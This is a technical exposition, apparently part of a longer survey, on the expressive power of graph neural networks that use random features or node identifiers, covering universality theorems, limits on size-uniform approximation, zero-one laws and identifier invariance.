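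A network still has to evaluate the sentence. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) proved that message-passing networks with global readout can compute every sentence of this logic. Roughly, each node's vector has one entry for each part of the formula, which is 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 otherwise. If two parts have the values $a$ and $b$, then "$a$ and $b$" is $\sigma(a + b - 1)$ and "$a$ or $b$" is $\sigma(a + b)$. To check whether at least $m$ neighbours have some property, a node sums their entries for it and computes $\sigma(\text{sum} - m + 1)$. For nodes that are not neighbours, it uses the sum over all nodes minus the neighbours' sum.

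Functions with more than two values need one more step. Since $\mathcal{G}_n$ is finite, $f$ takes only finitely many values $y_1, \dots, y_N$. For each value, build a network $g_i$ that answers the question "is $f(G) = y_i$?", and output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, g_i(G).$$

For example, the number of triangles in a ten-node graph is between 0 and 120, so 121 such networks are enough. Their errors add up, so each must be accurate to within $\varepsilon / (N \max_i |y_i|)$. (Abboud and colleagues leave out the $N$, but this slip is harmless because each $g_i$ can be made as accurate as needed.) All the networks can share the same codes, so their answers are all right at once whenever the codes are distinct.

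### One random number and one round

Each node's vector starts as $(r_v, 0, \dots, 0)$ in this proof, so one random entry per node is enough. The theorem still holds if the other entries contain ordinary features, such as the element of an atom. Extra random entries don't reduce what the network can express, because it can give them zero weight.

Often only some of the nodes need random values. If two neighbouring nodes of the hexagon carry different values and the other four carry none, two rounds of colour refinement give all six nodes different colours. The two triangles need four values, two in each triangle. Abboud and colleagues remark that a small fraction of the nodes is enough for most graphs, since message passing spreads the differences to the rest.

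Once the nodes have distinct codes, a single round of message passing can be enough. After one round, as in the triangle test, node $v$ can hold its one-hot code $e_v$ and the vector $s_v$ that marks its neighbours. The readout can then compute

$$\sum_{v} e_v\, s_v^\top,$$

which is the adjacency matrix. In the hexagon, node 1 contributes the first row, with ones in columns 2 and 6. A large enough neural network can compute any function of this matrix.

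*On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks* (Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for yes-or-no functions. If, in every graph in the set, $t$ rounds of colour refinement give each node its own colour, then $t + 1$ layers are enough. The first $t$ layers imitate the refinement, and the last one collects the edges. Three layers are therefore enough for the hexagon with two marked neighbours.

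This is consistent with Loukas's condition that the depth must be at least the graph's diameter, because his condition applies when information travels only along edges. The readout collects information from all nodes at once, so it has to process the whole graph in place of the earlier layers.

Identifiers can therefore help even on graphs that colour refinement already handles. On a path of 100 nodes, the colours settle only after 49 rounds, so a plain network needs 49 layers to make all the same distinctions. Pellizzoni and colleagues point out that very deep networks run into problems because the node vectors become too similar or have to hold too much information.

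### Weighted edges and numerical features

Many graphs in practice have directed edges and numerical features, such as a network of banks with the debts between them. There are infinitely many such graphs even with ten nodes, so a proof can no longer list them. Abboud and colleagues note that their theorem extends to weighted graphs if $f$ is continuous. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, go further and also specify the architecture. They use permutation-equivariant neural networks, or PENNs, in which the output for node $v$ is

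$$\rho\Big(x_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} \phi(x_v, a_{uv}, x_u),\ \sum_{w} \alpha\big(w\text{'s features},\ \textstyle\sum_{u \in N(w)} \psi(x_w, a_{uw}, x_u)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x_v$ holds the features of node $v$, $a_{uv}$ those of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $\rho$, $\phi$, $\alpha$ and $\psi$ are ordinary feedforward networks. The sum over $w$ runs over all nodes and acts as a global readout. Many standard architectures, including the sum-based network of Xu and colleagues, are special cases, at least approximately.

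The theorem fixes the number of nodes and covers every measurable function that is invariant or equivariant. Measurability is a very weak requirement that allows functions with sudden jumps, such as one that is 1 if the total debt exceeds some limit and 0 otherwise. For any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, some single-layer PENN is within $\varepsilon$ of the function with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The probability is over both the random graph and the random features, so the network may be wrong on some rare graphs whatever the features are. In that respect the guarantee is weaker than the one for graphs without features.

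The random features have to meet one condition: for every probability below 1, their possible values can be sorted into finitely many bins so that, with at least that probability, no two nodes share a bin. The numbers 1 to $n$, assigned in a fixed or random order, meet it with certainty. Independent uniform numbers also meet it, since with $M$ equal bins the chance of a shared bin is at most $n^2/M$. The 100 values that Sato and colleagues used are too few for graphs of 20 nodes, because two nodes often draw the same value and no choice of bins can then separate them.

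The construction is a larger version of the one-round argument. The network $\psi$ writes each edge's features into an $M \times M$ table, in the cell given by the bins of the two endpoints. Then $\alpha$ adds the node features, and the sum over all nodes completes the table. Finally, $\rho$ deletes the empty rows and columns, applies $f$ to what remains and picks out the value for node $v$. The proof doesn't need $\phi$, but Gonon and colleagues keep it because it often improves results in practice.

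For smooth functions they also bound the size of the networks. Suppose that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that $f$ has $s \geq 2$ continuous derivatives, all bounded by some constant. Then each of the four networks needs at most

$$C \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ layers and }\ C\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{p/(s-1)}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2 \ \text{ non-zero weights,}$$

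where $C$ and $p$ do not depend on $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is also stronger here: with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a single draw of random features works for all graphs at once.

The depth grows slowly, but the bound on the number of weights grows much faster. With one feature per node and one per edge, $p = 3 + 3M + M^2$. For $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, independent uniform features need $M = 2{,}000$ bins, which makes $p$ about 4 million. If $f$ has only two derivatives, halving the error then multiplies the bound by a number with 1.2 million digits. Random permutations of ten fixed identifiers need only ten bins, so $p$ falls to 133, and the approximation holds with certainty. Halving the error still multiplies the bound by about $10^{40}$. Most of the difference comes from the huge, nearly empty table that independent draws require, and 133 is not much more than the 110 numbers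 that describe the graph itself. These bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that networks must be this large.

### Size, training and examples

Some functions require enormous networks. A network with $W$ weights of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32W}$ different settings, so it can represent at most that many functions. There are $2^{12{,}293{,}434}$ yes-or-no functions on graphs with at most ten nodes, so some of them need at least 384,170 weights. There are about $6 \times 10^{38}$ graphs with 20 nodes, and by the same argument some functions on them need at least about $2 \times 10^{37}$ weights.

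The functions that people care about are usually much simpler than that. A description of the property "contains a triangle" only has to list the possible triples of codes, about 1.3 billion for 2,000 codes. The three-layer triangle test is far smaller. Abboud and colleagues stress that the size of their construction depends on how complicated a description the function needs.

Grohe (2023), in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, determined what these networks can compute when their size is limited. The network can be different for each $n$, but its depth must stay fixed, and its number of units and the total size of its weights may grow only polynomially with $n$. With random features and global readout, such networks can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions in the class TC⁰. These are the questions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer using threshold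 gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can compare and multiply numbers and count triangles. Random features help because they almost always put the nodes in a definite order, so a circuit can refer to each node by its position.

A fixed network cannot work for graphs of every size this way, because the slope $k$ in the coding layer grows with the cube of $n$. If $\delta$ stays the same, $k$ rises from 400,000 for ten nodes to $4 \times 10^{11}$ for 1,000 nodes. Nerem and colleagues prove that universality over all graph sizes fails if the network's sensitivity to its random features must stay bounded as graphs grow.

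The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and the coding layer would be hard to learn. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. But $\sigma$ is flat except in the narrow strips that produce fractions. Whenever the codes come out as the proof requires, a small change to the coding layer's weights has no effect, so gradient descent has no information about how to improve them. Networks can still learn to use random features, but they must find some other solution. Small networks trained by Abboud and colleagues reached over 95% accuracy on a task built to defeat plain networks.

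The theorem also doesn't give the number of examples needed to learn $f$. Its proof builds the network from the complete table of $f$, but a training set contains only some of the table's entries. If 1,000 of the graphs with at most ten nodes have yes-or-no labels, $2^{12{,}292{,}434}$ different functions fit those labels. Only one of them is correct, but a universal class contains approximations to all of them. Pellizzoni and colleagues study the number of examples needed separately and find that it depends heavily on which identifiers the nodes receive.

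## Does the guarantee hold as graphs grow?

Abboud and colleagues' theorem gives a separate network for each maximum graph size $n$. In practice, people train one network, often on small graphs because large ones take a lot of work to label, and run it with the same weights on larger graphs. Nerem and colleagues proved that, for several common architectures, there are graph properties that no single network with random features can approximate at every size.

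Write $\bar F(G)$ for the average output of a network $F$ on a graph $G$ over all draws of the random features. To approximate a target function $T$ at fixed size, we may choose a new network for every $n$. Size-uniform approximation requires one network $F$ with

$$|\bar F(G) - T(G)| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every graph } G \text{ of every size.}$$

A guarantee that holds at every size is hard to get even without graphs. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025) point out in *Repetition Makes Perfect* that no feedforward network with ReLU units, which return $\max(0, x)$, can approximate $x^2$ on all natural numbers. Such a network computes a function with finitely many straight pieces, so beyond some point it is a straight line. They compare a network that works at only one size to "a sort of lookup table".

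### From random numbers to a few colours

The proof of Nerem and colleagues assumes a limit on how strongly the output reacts to the random features. There must be a constant $L$, the same for all graph sizes, such that

$$|F(G, x) - F(G, x')| \leq L \cdot \max_v \|x_v - x'_v\|.$$

If no node's random value changes by more than $\delta$, the output changes by at most $L\delta$. Networks that aggregate with a mean, maximum or minimum and end with a mean over all nodes meet this condition. If each neighbour's value changes by at most $\delta$, their mean, maximum and minimum also change by at most $\delta$, so only the learned weights can enlarge the change. If each of four layers at most doubles it, $L$ is 16 whatever the size of the graph. Networks that use sums also meet the condition if they divide each sum by the number of nodes in the graph. Without that division, they meet it only on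 graphs that limit the number of neighbours, because 1,000 neighbours can change a sum by $1{,}000\delta$. The coding layer in Abboud and colleagues' proof does not meet the condition, since its slope grows with $n^3$.

Rounding every random number between 0 and 1 to the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced values moves each number by at most half the grid spacing, $1/(2m)$, so the output changes by at most $L/(2m)$. With $L = 10$ and $m = 100$, the change is at most 0.05 at every graph size. Finitely many random values, or colours, can therefore approximate everything that continuous random numbers can. But in a graph of 1,000 nodes, about ten nodes share each of the 100 colours, so a colour no longer identifies a single node.

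Trained networks perform almost as well when their random features are rounded. Nerem and colleagues rounded the features to two values without retraining the networks. On Abboud and colleagues' task, whose graphs encode logical formulas, the accuracy of a network with one random number per node fell from 98.68% to 98.62%. On Sato and colleagues' triangle task, with graphs of 100 nodes, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.940 to 0.934.

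### Hiding one bit behind many hexagons

Nerem and colleagues prove that a finite palette is sometimes too small by building pairs of graphs that differ in one detail. They start with $k$ pairs of nodes. In each pair, one node, the 0-end, is joined to all six nodes of a copy of the two triangles, and the other, the 1-end, is joined to all six nodes of a hexagon.

A gadget that Cai, Fürer and Immerman introduced in 1992 links two such input pairs to an output pair. It has four internal nodes, labelled 000, 011, 101 and 110. Node 011, for example, is adjacent to the 0-end of the first input pair, the 1-end of the second and the 1-end of the output pair. Because every label has an even number of ones, swapping the ends of one input pair preserves the gadget's connections only if the ends of the output pair swap too. A binary tree of these gadgets connects all $k$ pairs to a single root pair.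 One extra node, the marker, is adjacent to the root pair's 0-end in the first graph and to its 1-end in the second. Each graph has $20k - 5$ nodes.

A network must distinguish the triangles from the hexagon at all $k$ pairs to determine which root end carries the marker. If it fails at even one pair, swapping the ends of that pair, and of every pair on the way to the root, turns the first graph into the second without any change the network can detect.

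With $q$ colours, all six nodes of a block receive the same colour with probability $q^{-5}$. Both blocks at a pair do so with probability $q^{-10}$, and colour refinement then sees no more than it would without identifiers. One pass through the network can therefore reveal the difference with probability at most $(1 - q^{-10})^k$. To tell the two graphs apart with two-thirds reliability, the number $s$ of independent passes per graph must satisfy

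$$s \geq \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - q^{-10})^{-k} = \exp\!\big(\Omega(n/q^{10})\big).$$

With two colours, this gives about 5,800 passes for 200,000 nodes and about 100 million for 400,000 nodes. Adding colours works much better than adding passes, since one pass is enough with $3n^2$ colours.

Non-universality follows by contradiction. Let $T$ be 1 on the second graph of every pair and 0 on all other graphs, and suppose that a network with $L = 10$ and one random number per node approximates $T$ to within 1/4. Its average outputs on the two graphs then differ by more than 1/2. Rounding to 40 colours changes each average by at most 1/8, so the averages still differ by more than 1/4. By a standard bound on averages, about 23,000 passes would be enough to detect this difference, whatever the size of the graphs. But the number of passes required grows exponentially with $n$ and eventually exceeds 23,000.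 The same argument works for any $L$. It also works if no node has more than eight neighbours, where plain sums meet the condition too, and separately if any two nodes are at most two steps apart.

In this example, failure is guaranteed only on very large graphs, since the lower bound does not pass 23,000 until about $2 \times 10^{18}$ nodes. Networks may fail much earlier, because other colourings can also hide a pair. For example, colour refinement cannot distinguish a hexagon coloured 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 from two triangles each coloured 1, 2, 3. The theorem rules out universality over all sizes, but it gives no evidence of failure at the sizes people use.

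### What it costs to drop the limit

A critic could reject the limit on sensitivity because it restricts the network and has nothing to do with the task. Without the limit, though, larger graphs require more numerical precision. Among $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, the closest two are typically about $1/n^2$ apart. For 1,000 nodes that gap is a millionth, which a 32-bit floating-point number can resolve. For a million nodes the gap is $10^{-12}$, which is too small for 32 bits. Storing finer values takes little memory, since $3n^2$ colours need 22 bits per node for 1,000 nodes and 42 bits for a million. Making a network respond to such small differences is harder, because $L$ must grow roughly as $n^2$, and rounding errors inside the network grow with it.

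Nodes are easier to tell apart when each has several random numbers. With eight per node, the two closest nodes in a graph of 1,000 typically differ by about 0.1 in at least one of the numbers, and the two closest in a graph of a million by about 0.02. A network of moderate sensitivity can therefore distinguish the nodes of quite large graphs, although any fixed number of random values per node eventually fails as the graph grows.

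Rosenbluth and Grohe drop a different restriction, the fixed number of layers. Their recurrent network repeats one layer, with sum aggregation and ReLU units, until an entry of the node's vector signals that the computation is finished. Each node receives the size of the graph as input. For every algorithm that message passing permits, one such network can carry it out on graphs of all sizes. With random features, the same holds for every graph algorithm on connected graphs, and the extra time and memory grow only polynomially.

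This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nerem and colleagues, because repeating a layer also multiplies its sensitivity. In Rosenbluth and Grohe's construction, a single number can hold a whole string of bits:

$$b_1 b_2 \dots b_k \ \mapsto\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

The string 10 becomes $3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. Strings that start with 0 give numbers below 1/2, and strings that start with 1 give numbers of at least 3/4, so a continuous unit can read the first bit without error. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit brings the next bit into position. Ten such steps multiply a difference by about a million.

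The weights need only finite precision, but the stored numbers get longer as the graph grows. Encoding the information a node has received about its graph can take on the order of $n^3 \log n$ bits, while a 64-bit floating-point number can hold about 26 bits in this encoding. The result therefore describes what the architecture can compute in principle, with exact arithmetic.

A single network for all graph sizes may also be unnecessary. *Is Uniform Expressivity Too Restrictive?* (Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto, 2024) studies plain networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which are smooth and level off at both ends. There are simple logical questions about a node's surroundings that no single network of this kind can answer for graphs of all sizes. But if no node has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, a network whose size grows as $\log\log\Delta$ can answer them, and for a billion neighbours $\log_2\log_2\Delta$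 is about 5.

### What a fixed palette can do

Two colours are enough to distinguish the triangles from the hexagon, and any number of copies of one from the same number of copies of the other. Nerem and colleagues give each node $v$ a random colour $x_v$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Each node then replaces its value with the average of its neighbours' values, and this is done three times. The result $m_v$ is the average colour at the end of all three-step walks from $v$. The network outputs the mean of $|x_v + m_v|$ over all nodes, which equals the mean of $1 + x_v m_v$. The product of two different nodes' colours is zero on average, so the expected value of $x_v m_v$ is the probability that a random three-step walk from $v$ returns to $v$. This probability is 1/4 in a triangle, where two of the eight walks go all the way round, and 0 in the hexagon. The average output is therefore 1.25 for the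 triangles and 1 for the hexagon.

Colour coding, an older algorithmic technique, extends this to finding any fixed tree of $k$ nodes in a graph of any size:

1. Every node draws one of $k$ colours.
2. For each part of the tree and each set of colours, every node records whether a copy of that part with exactly those colours hangs from it.
3. Two partial copies may combine only if they have no colour in common, which guarantees that they have no node in common.

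The network never detects a tree that isn't there, but it finds a given copy only if all $k$ nodes receive different colours. This has probability $k!/k^k$, or 9.4% for four nodes, so 50 passes reduce the risk of a miss at any given node to below 1%. The number of passes needed depends only on the tree's size, but it rises quickly, and a ten-node tree needs about 12,700 for the same risk.

The other positive result concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect all nodes with the smallest total edge weight. An edge belongs to every such tree if it is the single lightest edge between some group of nodes and the rest. Nerem and colleagues consider only groups of fewer than $k$ nodes. To test an edge, the network ignores it and all heavier edges, and each endpoint collects the colours it can still reach. If the two collections differ and one has fewer than $k$ colours, the network accepts the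 edge. For a given error rate, a fixed number of colours, layers and passes is enough for graphs of any size.

When all weights are equal, these edges are bridges, whose removal disconnects part of the graph. Nerem and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 16 and 32 nodes to find bridges that cut off exactly $b$ nodes, and tested them on graphs of 512 nodes. The balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate:

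| Size cut off | No colours | 2 colours | 32 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | 50% | 2.47% | 0.20% |
| 6 nodes | 50% | 9.01% | 6.41% |

The six-node figures overstate how well the networks performed. Nearly all edges are negative examples, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors. Only 13.5% of the edges that the 32-colour networks marked were correct, and they wrongly marked 92.8% of the bridges that cut off seven nodes. They had learned to detect when a bridge cuts off a small part of the graph, but not to count the nodes in that part exactly.

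Nerem and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for learning a size-uniform function from finitely many graphs. The target must change little between graphs whose randomly coloured neighbourhoods have similar distributions. Under this condition, some finite training set includes a close enough match for every graph of every size. A low training loss on that set, with a penalty for excess sensitivity, then guarantees a low error on all graphs. The theorem requires this particular set, which may be enormous, and a random sample may not work. The loss must also be very low. With 1,000 training graphs, it must be below 0.000025 to guarantee an error of 0.1 on every graph.

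Neither random colours nor higher-order colour refinement is stronger than the other. Nerem and colleagues use a version of 2-WL that assigns colours to pairs of nodes and is as powerful as the refinement on triples described earlier. It separates all the marker graphs, because it can count the triangles in each block and follow the gadgets up to the root. Random colours can also succeed where $k$-WL fails. Suppose $k$-WL confuses two graphs, and a path of new nodes is attached to each original node. If each new node randomly receives one of two colours, the colours along each path form a binary identifier. For 1,000 original nodes, paths of 22 new nodes make all the identifiers different with probability at least 5/6. A network built for that pair of graphs can then tell them apart in a single pass, while $k$-WL still fails.

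### Typical large graphs

The marker graphs are rare by design, so typical graphs need a separate analysis. In the Erdős–Rényi model, an edge joins each pair of nodes independently with probability $r$. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan, 2023) proves that, as such graphs grow, the probability that a yes-or-no network outputs "yes" tends to 0 or 1. This holds for both trained and untrained weights, apart from borderline values.

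The law still holds when nodes have random features. Adam-Day and colleagues treat these features first as part of the input and then as part of the network, and the same theorem covers both cases. It applies to networks that aggregate with plain sums and have a global readout in every layer, as long as the activation function is constant below some input value and above another, and the final pooling takes a mean or maximum.

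In a graph of 10,000 nodes with $r = 1/2$ and random values between 0 and 1, each node's sum over its neighbours is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 32. The activation function levels off far below 2,500, so unless the weights cancel such large sums, all nodes end up with the same vector. The network then cannot determine, for example, whether a large graph has an even number of nodes.

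Adam-Day and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a property obeys a zero-one law for $r = 1/2$, some network with random features gives the correct answer with probability at least $1 - \delta$ on a random graph of each size. This is far weaker than size-uniform approximation, which requires a good answer on every graph. The network in the proof uses Abboud and colleagues' construction up to some size and gives a constant answer beyond it. For connectivity, it would classify every large graph as connected, even one made of two separate halves. In experiments with random weights, networks that averaged over neighbours converged to a single answer at around 1,000 nodes, and those that used sums did so only on larger graphs.

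Erdős–Rényi graphs have no large-scale structure. *On the Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (Keriven, Bietti and Vaiter, 2021) studies graphs in which each node has a hidden position or community that determines how likely it is to be joined to each other node. If nodes in every community have the same average number of neighbours, a plain network's outputs become the same for every node as the graph grows. Keriven and colleagues use non-random identifiers, marking one node at a time, running the network for each mark, and averaging the results before a second network processes them. The numbering of the nodes therefore has no effect.

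However, the effect of marking a single node vanishes as the graph grows. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, a vector with a 1 for the marked node and 0 for every other node has a root-mean-square size of 0.01. Keriven and colleagues therefore replace the mark with the number of two-step paths from the marked node to each node, suitably scaled. Under a mild condition on the edge probabilities, the network can then give every community its own output if no two separate groups of communities contain the same share of the nodes. Communities with 50%, 30% and 20% of the nodes don't meet this second condition, because the two smaller ones together contain as many nodes as the largest.

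Keriven and colleagues prove universality for several such families of random graphs, but only for functions of the hidden structure, so the result does not cover fine details like the marker's position. When the edges are random, their convergence proof also requires the average number of neighbours to be well above $\sqrt{n \log n}$. For 10,000 nodes this threshold is about 300, far more than the few bonds an atom has.

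## Why does the output depend on arbitrary identifiers, and can that be forbidden?

A network with identifiers computes a function $f(G, X, I)$, where $G$ is the graph, $X$ holds the node features and $I$ is the assignment of identifiers. The right answer depends only on $G$ and $X$. Message passing guarantees that renumbering all three together changes nothing, because every node then keeps its own identifier:

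$$f(PG, PX, PI) = f(G, X, I).$$

Permutation equivariance guarantees nothing if the identifiers move to other nodes while the graph stays the same. Whether the output changes then depends on the weights, and almost any choice of weights lets the identifiers affect it.

### Three kinds of invariance

The strictest requirement is identifier invariance, which means that $f(G, X, I) = f(G, X, I')$ for any two assignments $I$ and $I'$ of distinct identifiers. Random identifiers allow two weaker requirements. Invariance in distribution means that a graph and its renumbered copies give each possible output with the same probability. Invariance in expectation means only that their average outputs are equal.

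Suppose each node in a three-node path draws a random number between 0 and 1, and a network outputs 1 if the middle node has the largest number and 0 otherwise. The network can recognise the middle node because only that node has two neighbours. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 draw 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 1 when node 2 is in the middle, but 0 when the same path is numbered with node 1 in the middle. The network is therefore not identifier invariant. But each node is equally likely to draw the largest number, so under every numbering the output is 1 with probability 1/3 and its average is 1/3.

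The same holds for any message-passing network whose nodes draw their values independently from one distribution. Shuffling these values does not change their joint distribution, so $f(PG, PX, I)$ has the same distribution as $f(PG, PX, PI)$, which equals $f(G, X, I)$. Equal distributions have equal averages, so the output is also invariant in expectation. Abboud and colleagues describe their networks as invariant in expectation, but their argument also implies invariance in distribution.

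Fixed indices guarantee none of the three kinds of invariance. If node $i$ always receives the identifier $i$, the network outputs 1 only when the middle node is number 3, so renumbering the nodes can change the output. A network can also be invariant in expectation alone. Suppose node 1 always gets the identifier 0.5, the other nodes draw theirs at random, and the network outputs the middle node's identifier. The average output is 0.5 under every numbering, but the output varies between draws only if the middle node is not number 1.

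Invariance in distribution does not make a single answer reliable. As Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out, if two assignments give different classes for the same graph, at least one is wrong. If the most common answer comes from 70% of the assignments, a single pass is right at most 70% of the time. For numerical predictions, the expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance across assignments, so a network that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.01. Averaging over many passes reduces this variance but multiplies the running time.

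An accurate network, however, must be nearly invariant. In Abboud and colleagues' theorem, each pass is within $\varepsilon$ of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$, so two passes on the same graph differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2\delta$. An invariant network need not be accurate, since a network that ignores its input is perfectly invariant.

All this assumes that each graph has a single right answer, but some tasks allow several. Rotating the hexagon by one place leaves the graph unchanged but moves every identifier to the next node. An identifier-invariant network must keep its outputs the same, while an equivariant network must move them along by one place. Both can hold only if all six outputs are equal, so a network with both properties cannot choose two opposite nodes as a dominating set. Tasks that require breaking ties therefore need outputs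 that depend on the identifiers.

### Which layers can be invariant?

A network can be invariant to identifiers on every training graph but not on new graphs. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove this with a function that outputs a property of the graph, such as whether some walk uses every edge exactly once, if the graph is in the training set, and the sum of all identifiers otherwise. A large enough network can compute this function because it can reconstruct the graph and look it up in a finite list.

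Training is unlikely to produce that particular function, but a single ReLU unit can do something similar. Let $r_v$ be a random number between 0 and 1 and $d_v$ the number of neighbours of node $v$. The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r_v + d_v - 5)$$

outputs 0 for every node with at most four neighbours and $r_v$ for a node with five. If the training set contains only small organic molecules, in which no atom has more than four neighbours, the unit always outputs 0. Its gradient is 0 too, so training has no reason to change it. The identifiers first affect the output when the network meets a graph with a five-neighbour node.

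Making every layer invariant to the choice of identifiers would stop the output from depending on them, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that it also removes all the power they add. The output of an invariant first layer doesn't depend on the identifiers, so later layers receive the same kind of vectors as in a plain network. The first layer gains nothing either, if it is continuous. If all the identifiers approach 1 while staying distinct, its output never changes, so by continuity the output is the same when they all equal 1. A plain network can do the same by giving every node a constant feature. All the nodes of the triangles and the hexagon therefore get the same vector from the first layer.

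Their proof assumes that each node sums the messages it receives, and the theorem can fail without this assumption. Suppose each node compares the largest and smallest identifiers among its neighbours and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. This layer is identifier invariant, and its output shows whether the node has at least two neighbours. A network without identifiers that takes maxima cannot compute this if all nodes have the same features. Identifiers give no such gain with sums, because sums can count neighbours without them.

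To go beyond colour refinement, a network with sums therefore needs at least one layer that depends on the identifiers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use the triangle test described earlier to prove that three layers are enough, even if the last is invariant. An earlier version of their work, *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024), has a more direct test, in which each node checks whether its own identifier comes back to it. As printed, the test fails because nodes send only their own identifiers. It works if nodes forward exactly what they received in the previous round, because an identifier then returns to its owner in the third round only if the owner lies in a triangle.

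The 2024 paper leaves open whether two layers can go beyond colour refinement. The earlier count of identifiers within two steps shows that they can, since it needs only two layers and is invariant if the second layer outputs only the count.

These theorems are the reason why Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' training penalty, ICON, acts only on the last layer.

### Equality tests need a jump

An identifier-invariant function can use identifiers only to tell which are equal. The 2024 paper shows this with a "matching oracle", which reports whether two nodes are the same. The oracle can replace the identifiers in any program that computes an invariant function. Whenever the program needs a node's identifier, the oracle is used to compare that node with those that have already come up, and a new node gets the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. These numbers are also a valid assignment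 of identifiers, so the program's output does not change.

An equality test drops from 1 to 0 when two numbers differ even slightly, which a continuous function cannot do. This explains the result of Soeteman and colleagues mentioned earlier. They call a network key-invariant if its yes-or-no classification of a node is the same for every assignment of distinct real numbers to the nodes, even if the numerical output varies.

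Consider the question "does this node lie in a triangle?", and suppose that a key-invariant network with continuous functions always gives a positive output for yes and a negative one for no. A ring of twelve nodes leads to a contradiction:

1. Repeat the numbering 1, 2, 3 of a triangle four times around the ring. As with the hexagon earlier, the outputs are positive and stay positive after a small change makes all twelve values distinct. By key-invariance, the network then answers yes on the ring under every assignment.
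2. Number a ring of four nodes 1, 2, 3, 4, and repeat this pattern three times around the ring of twelve. The outputs on the small ring are negative, so by the same reasoning the network answers no on the large one.

The general proof uses coverings. A graph covers another if its nodes can be matched to the other's, possibly several to one, so that features agree and each node's neighbours correspond one-to-one to the neighbours of its counterpart. For example, the ring of twelve covers both the triangle and the ring of four. Frank Leighton proved in 1982 that any two connected graphs that colour refinement fails to distinguish have a common finite cover. The network gives a graph and its covers the same answer, whether yes or no, so even with identifiers it cannot distinguish two such graphs.

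The theorem is about networks without a global readout, but adding one would not distinguish the triangles from the hexagon, because with the repeated numbering 1, 2, 3, each value occurs the same number of times in both graphs.

### What a looser rule or a jump makes possible

The second step above needs the output for "no" to be strictly negative. If 0 also counts as "no", a tiny change in the identifiers can turn a "no" into a "yes", so a "no" doesn't necessarily carry over to covers. A "yes" still carries over, including from the triangle to the hexagon, so the triangle question remains impossible to answer.

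Some other questions become possible. Mark one node of a triangle and two opposite nodes of a hexagon. From any unmarked node, in either graph, exactly one neighbour has a mark and exactly one two-step walk ends at a marked node. In the triangle, the neighbour and the end of the walk are the same node. In the hexagon they are different nodes, but colour refinement cannot detect this. Soeteman and colleagues' network collects the identifiers $k$ and $k'$ of the two marked nodes and outputs

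$$|s(k) - s(k')|,$$

where the sigmoid function $s$ maps every real number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0 in the triangle and positive in the hexagon under every assignment of distinct identifiers. But there is no minimum size for the positive output. Identifiers of 0.50 and 0.51 give only about 0.002, which a slightly misplaced threshold would turn into a no.

The opposite question, whether both routes lead to the same node, can be answered only if 0 counts as yes. Recognising an unmarked hexagon is impossible under either rule. If 0 counts as no, answering yes for the hexagon means also answering yes for the ring of twelve. If 0 counts as yes, answering no for the triangle means also answering no for the hexagon.

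Discontinuous functions permit exact equality tests. With maximum aggregation, piecewise linear functions with jumps are enough to recognise any given connected graph. To recognise a hexagon, the network finds the identifiers in descending order until it has six, and checks that there are no more. It then tries all 720 ways of matching them to the nodes of a hexagon. The result is the same however the identifiers were assigned. But no key-invariant network with maximum aggregation can determine whether a node has an even number of neighbours, whatever update functions it uses, although a plain network with sum aggregation can do so with a suitable continuous function.

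### What this means for ReLU networks

ReLU networks are continuous, so the negative results apply to them. If a key-invariant ReLU network with sum aggregation always outputs at least 1 for yes and at most 0 for no, replacing every identifier with the number 1 leaves all its answers unchanged. The same network could therefore give those answers without identifiers.

Soeteman and colleagues leave open whether ReLU networks with sums gain anything from arbitrary real identifiers when positive outputs may be arbitrarily small. In this case, they do gain if the identifiers come from a bounded interval, because the network for the marked nodes then works without the sigmoid. ReLU networks that take maxima gain even from unbounded identifiers, because the difference between the largest and smallest identifiers among a node's neighbours is positive exactly when the node has at least two neighbours.

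As noted earlier, a minimum spacing between identifiers removes the obstacle. The function

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 100\,|a - b|)$$

is easy to build from ReLU units. It is 1 if the identifiers $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 if they are at least 0.01 apart. For identifiers 0.001 apart it gives 0.9, so it treats them as almost equal. A network that uses it for all its comparisons can be exactly invariant on identifiers with a spacing of 0.01. With random real numbers, it risks an error only when two of the nodes it compares draw values less than 0.01 apart.

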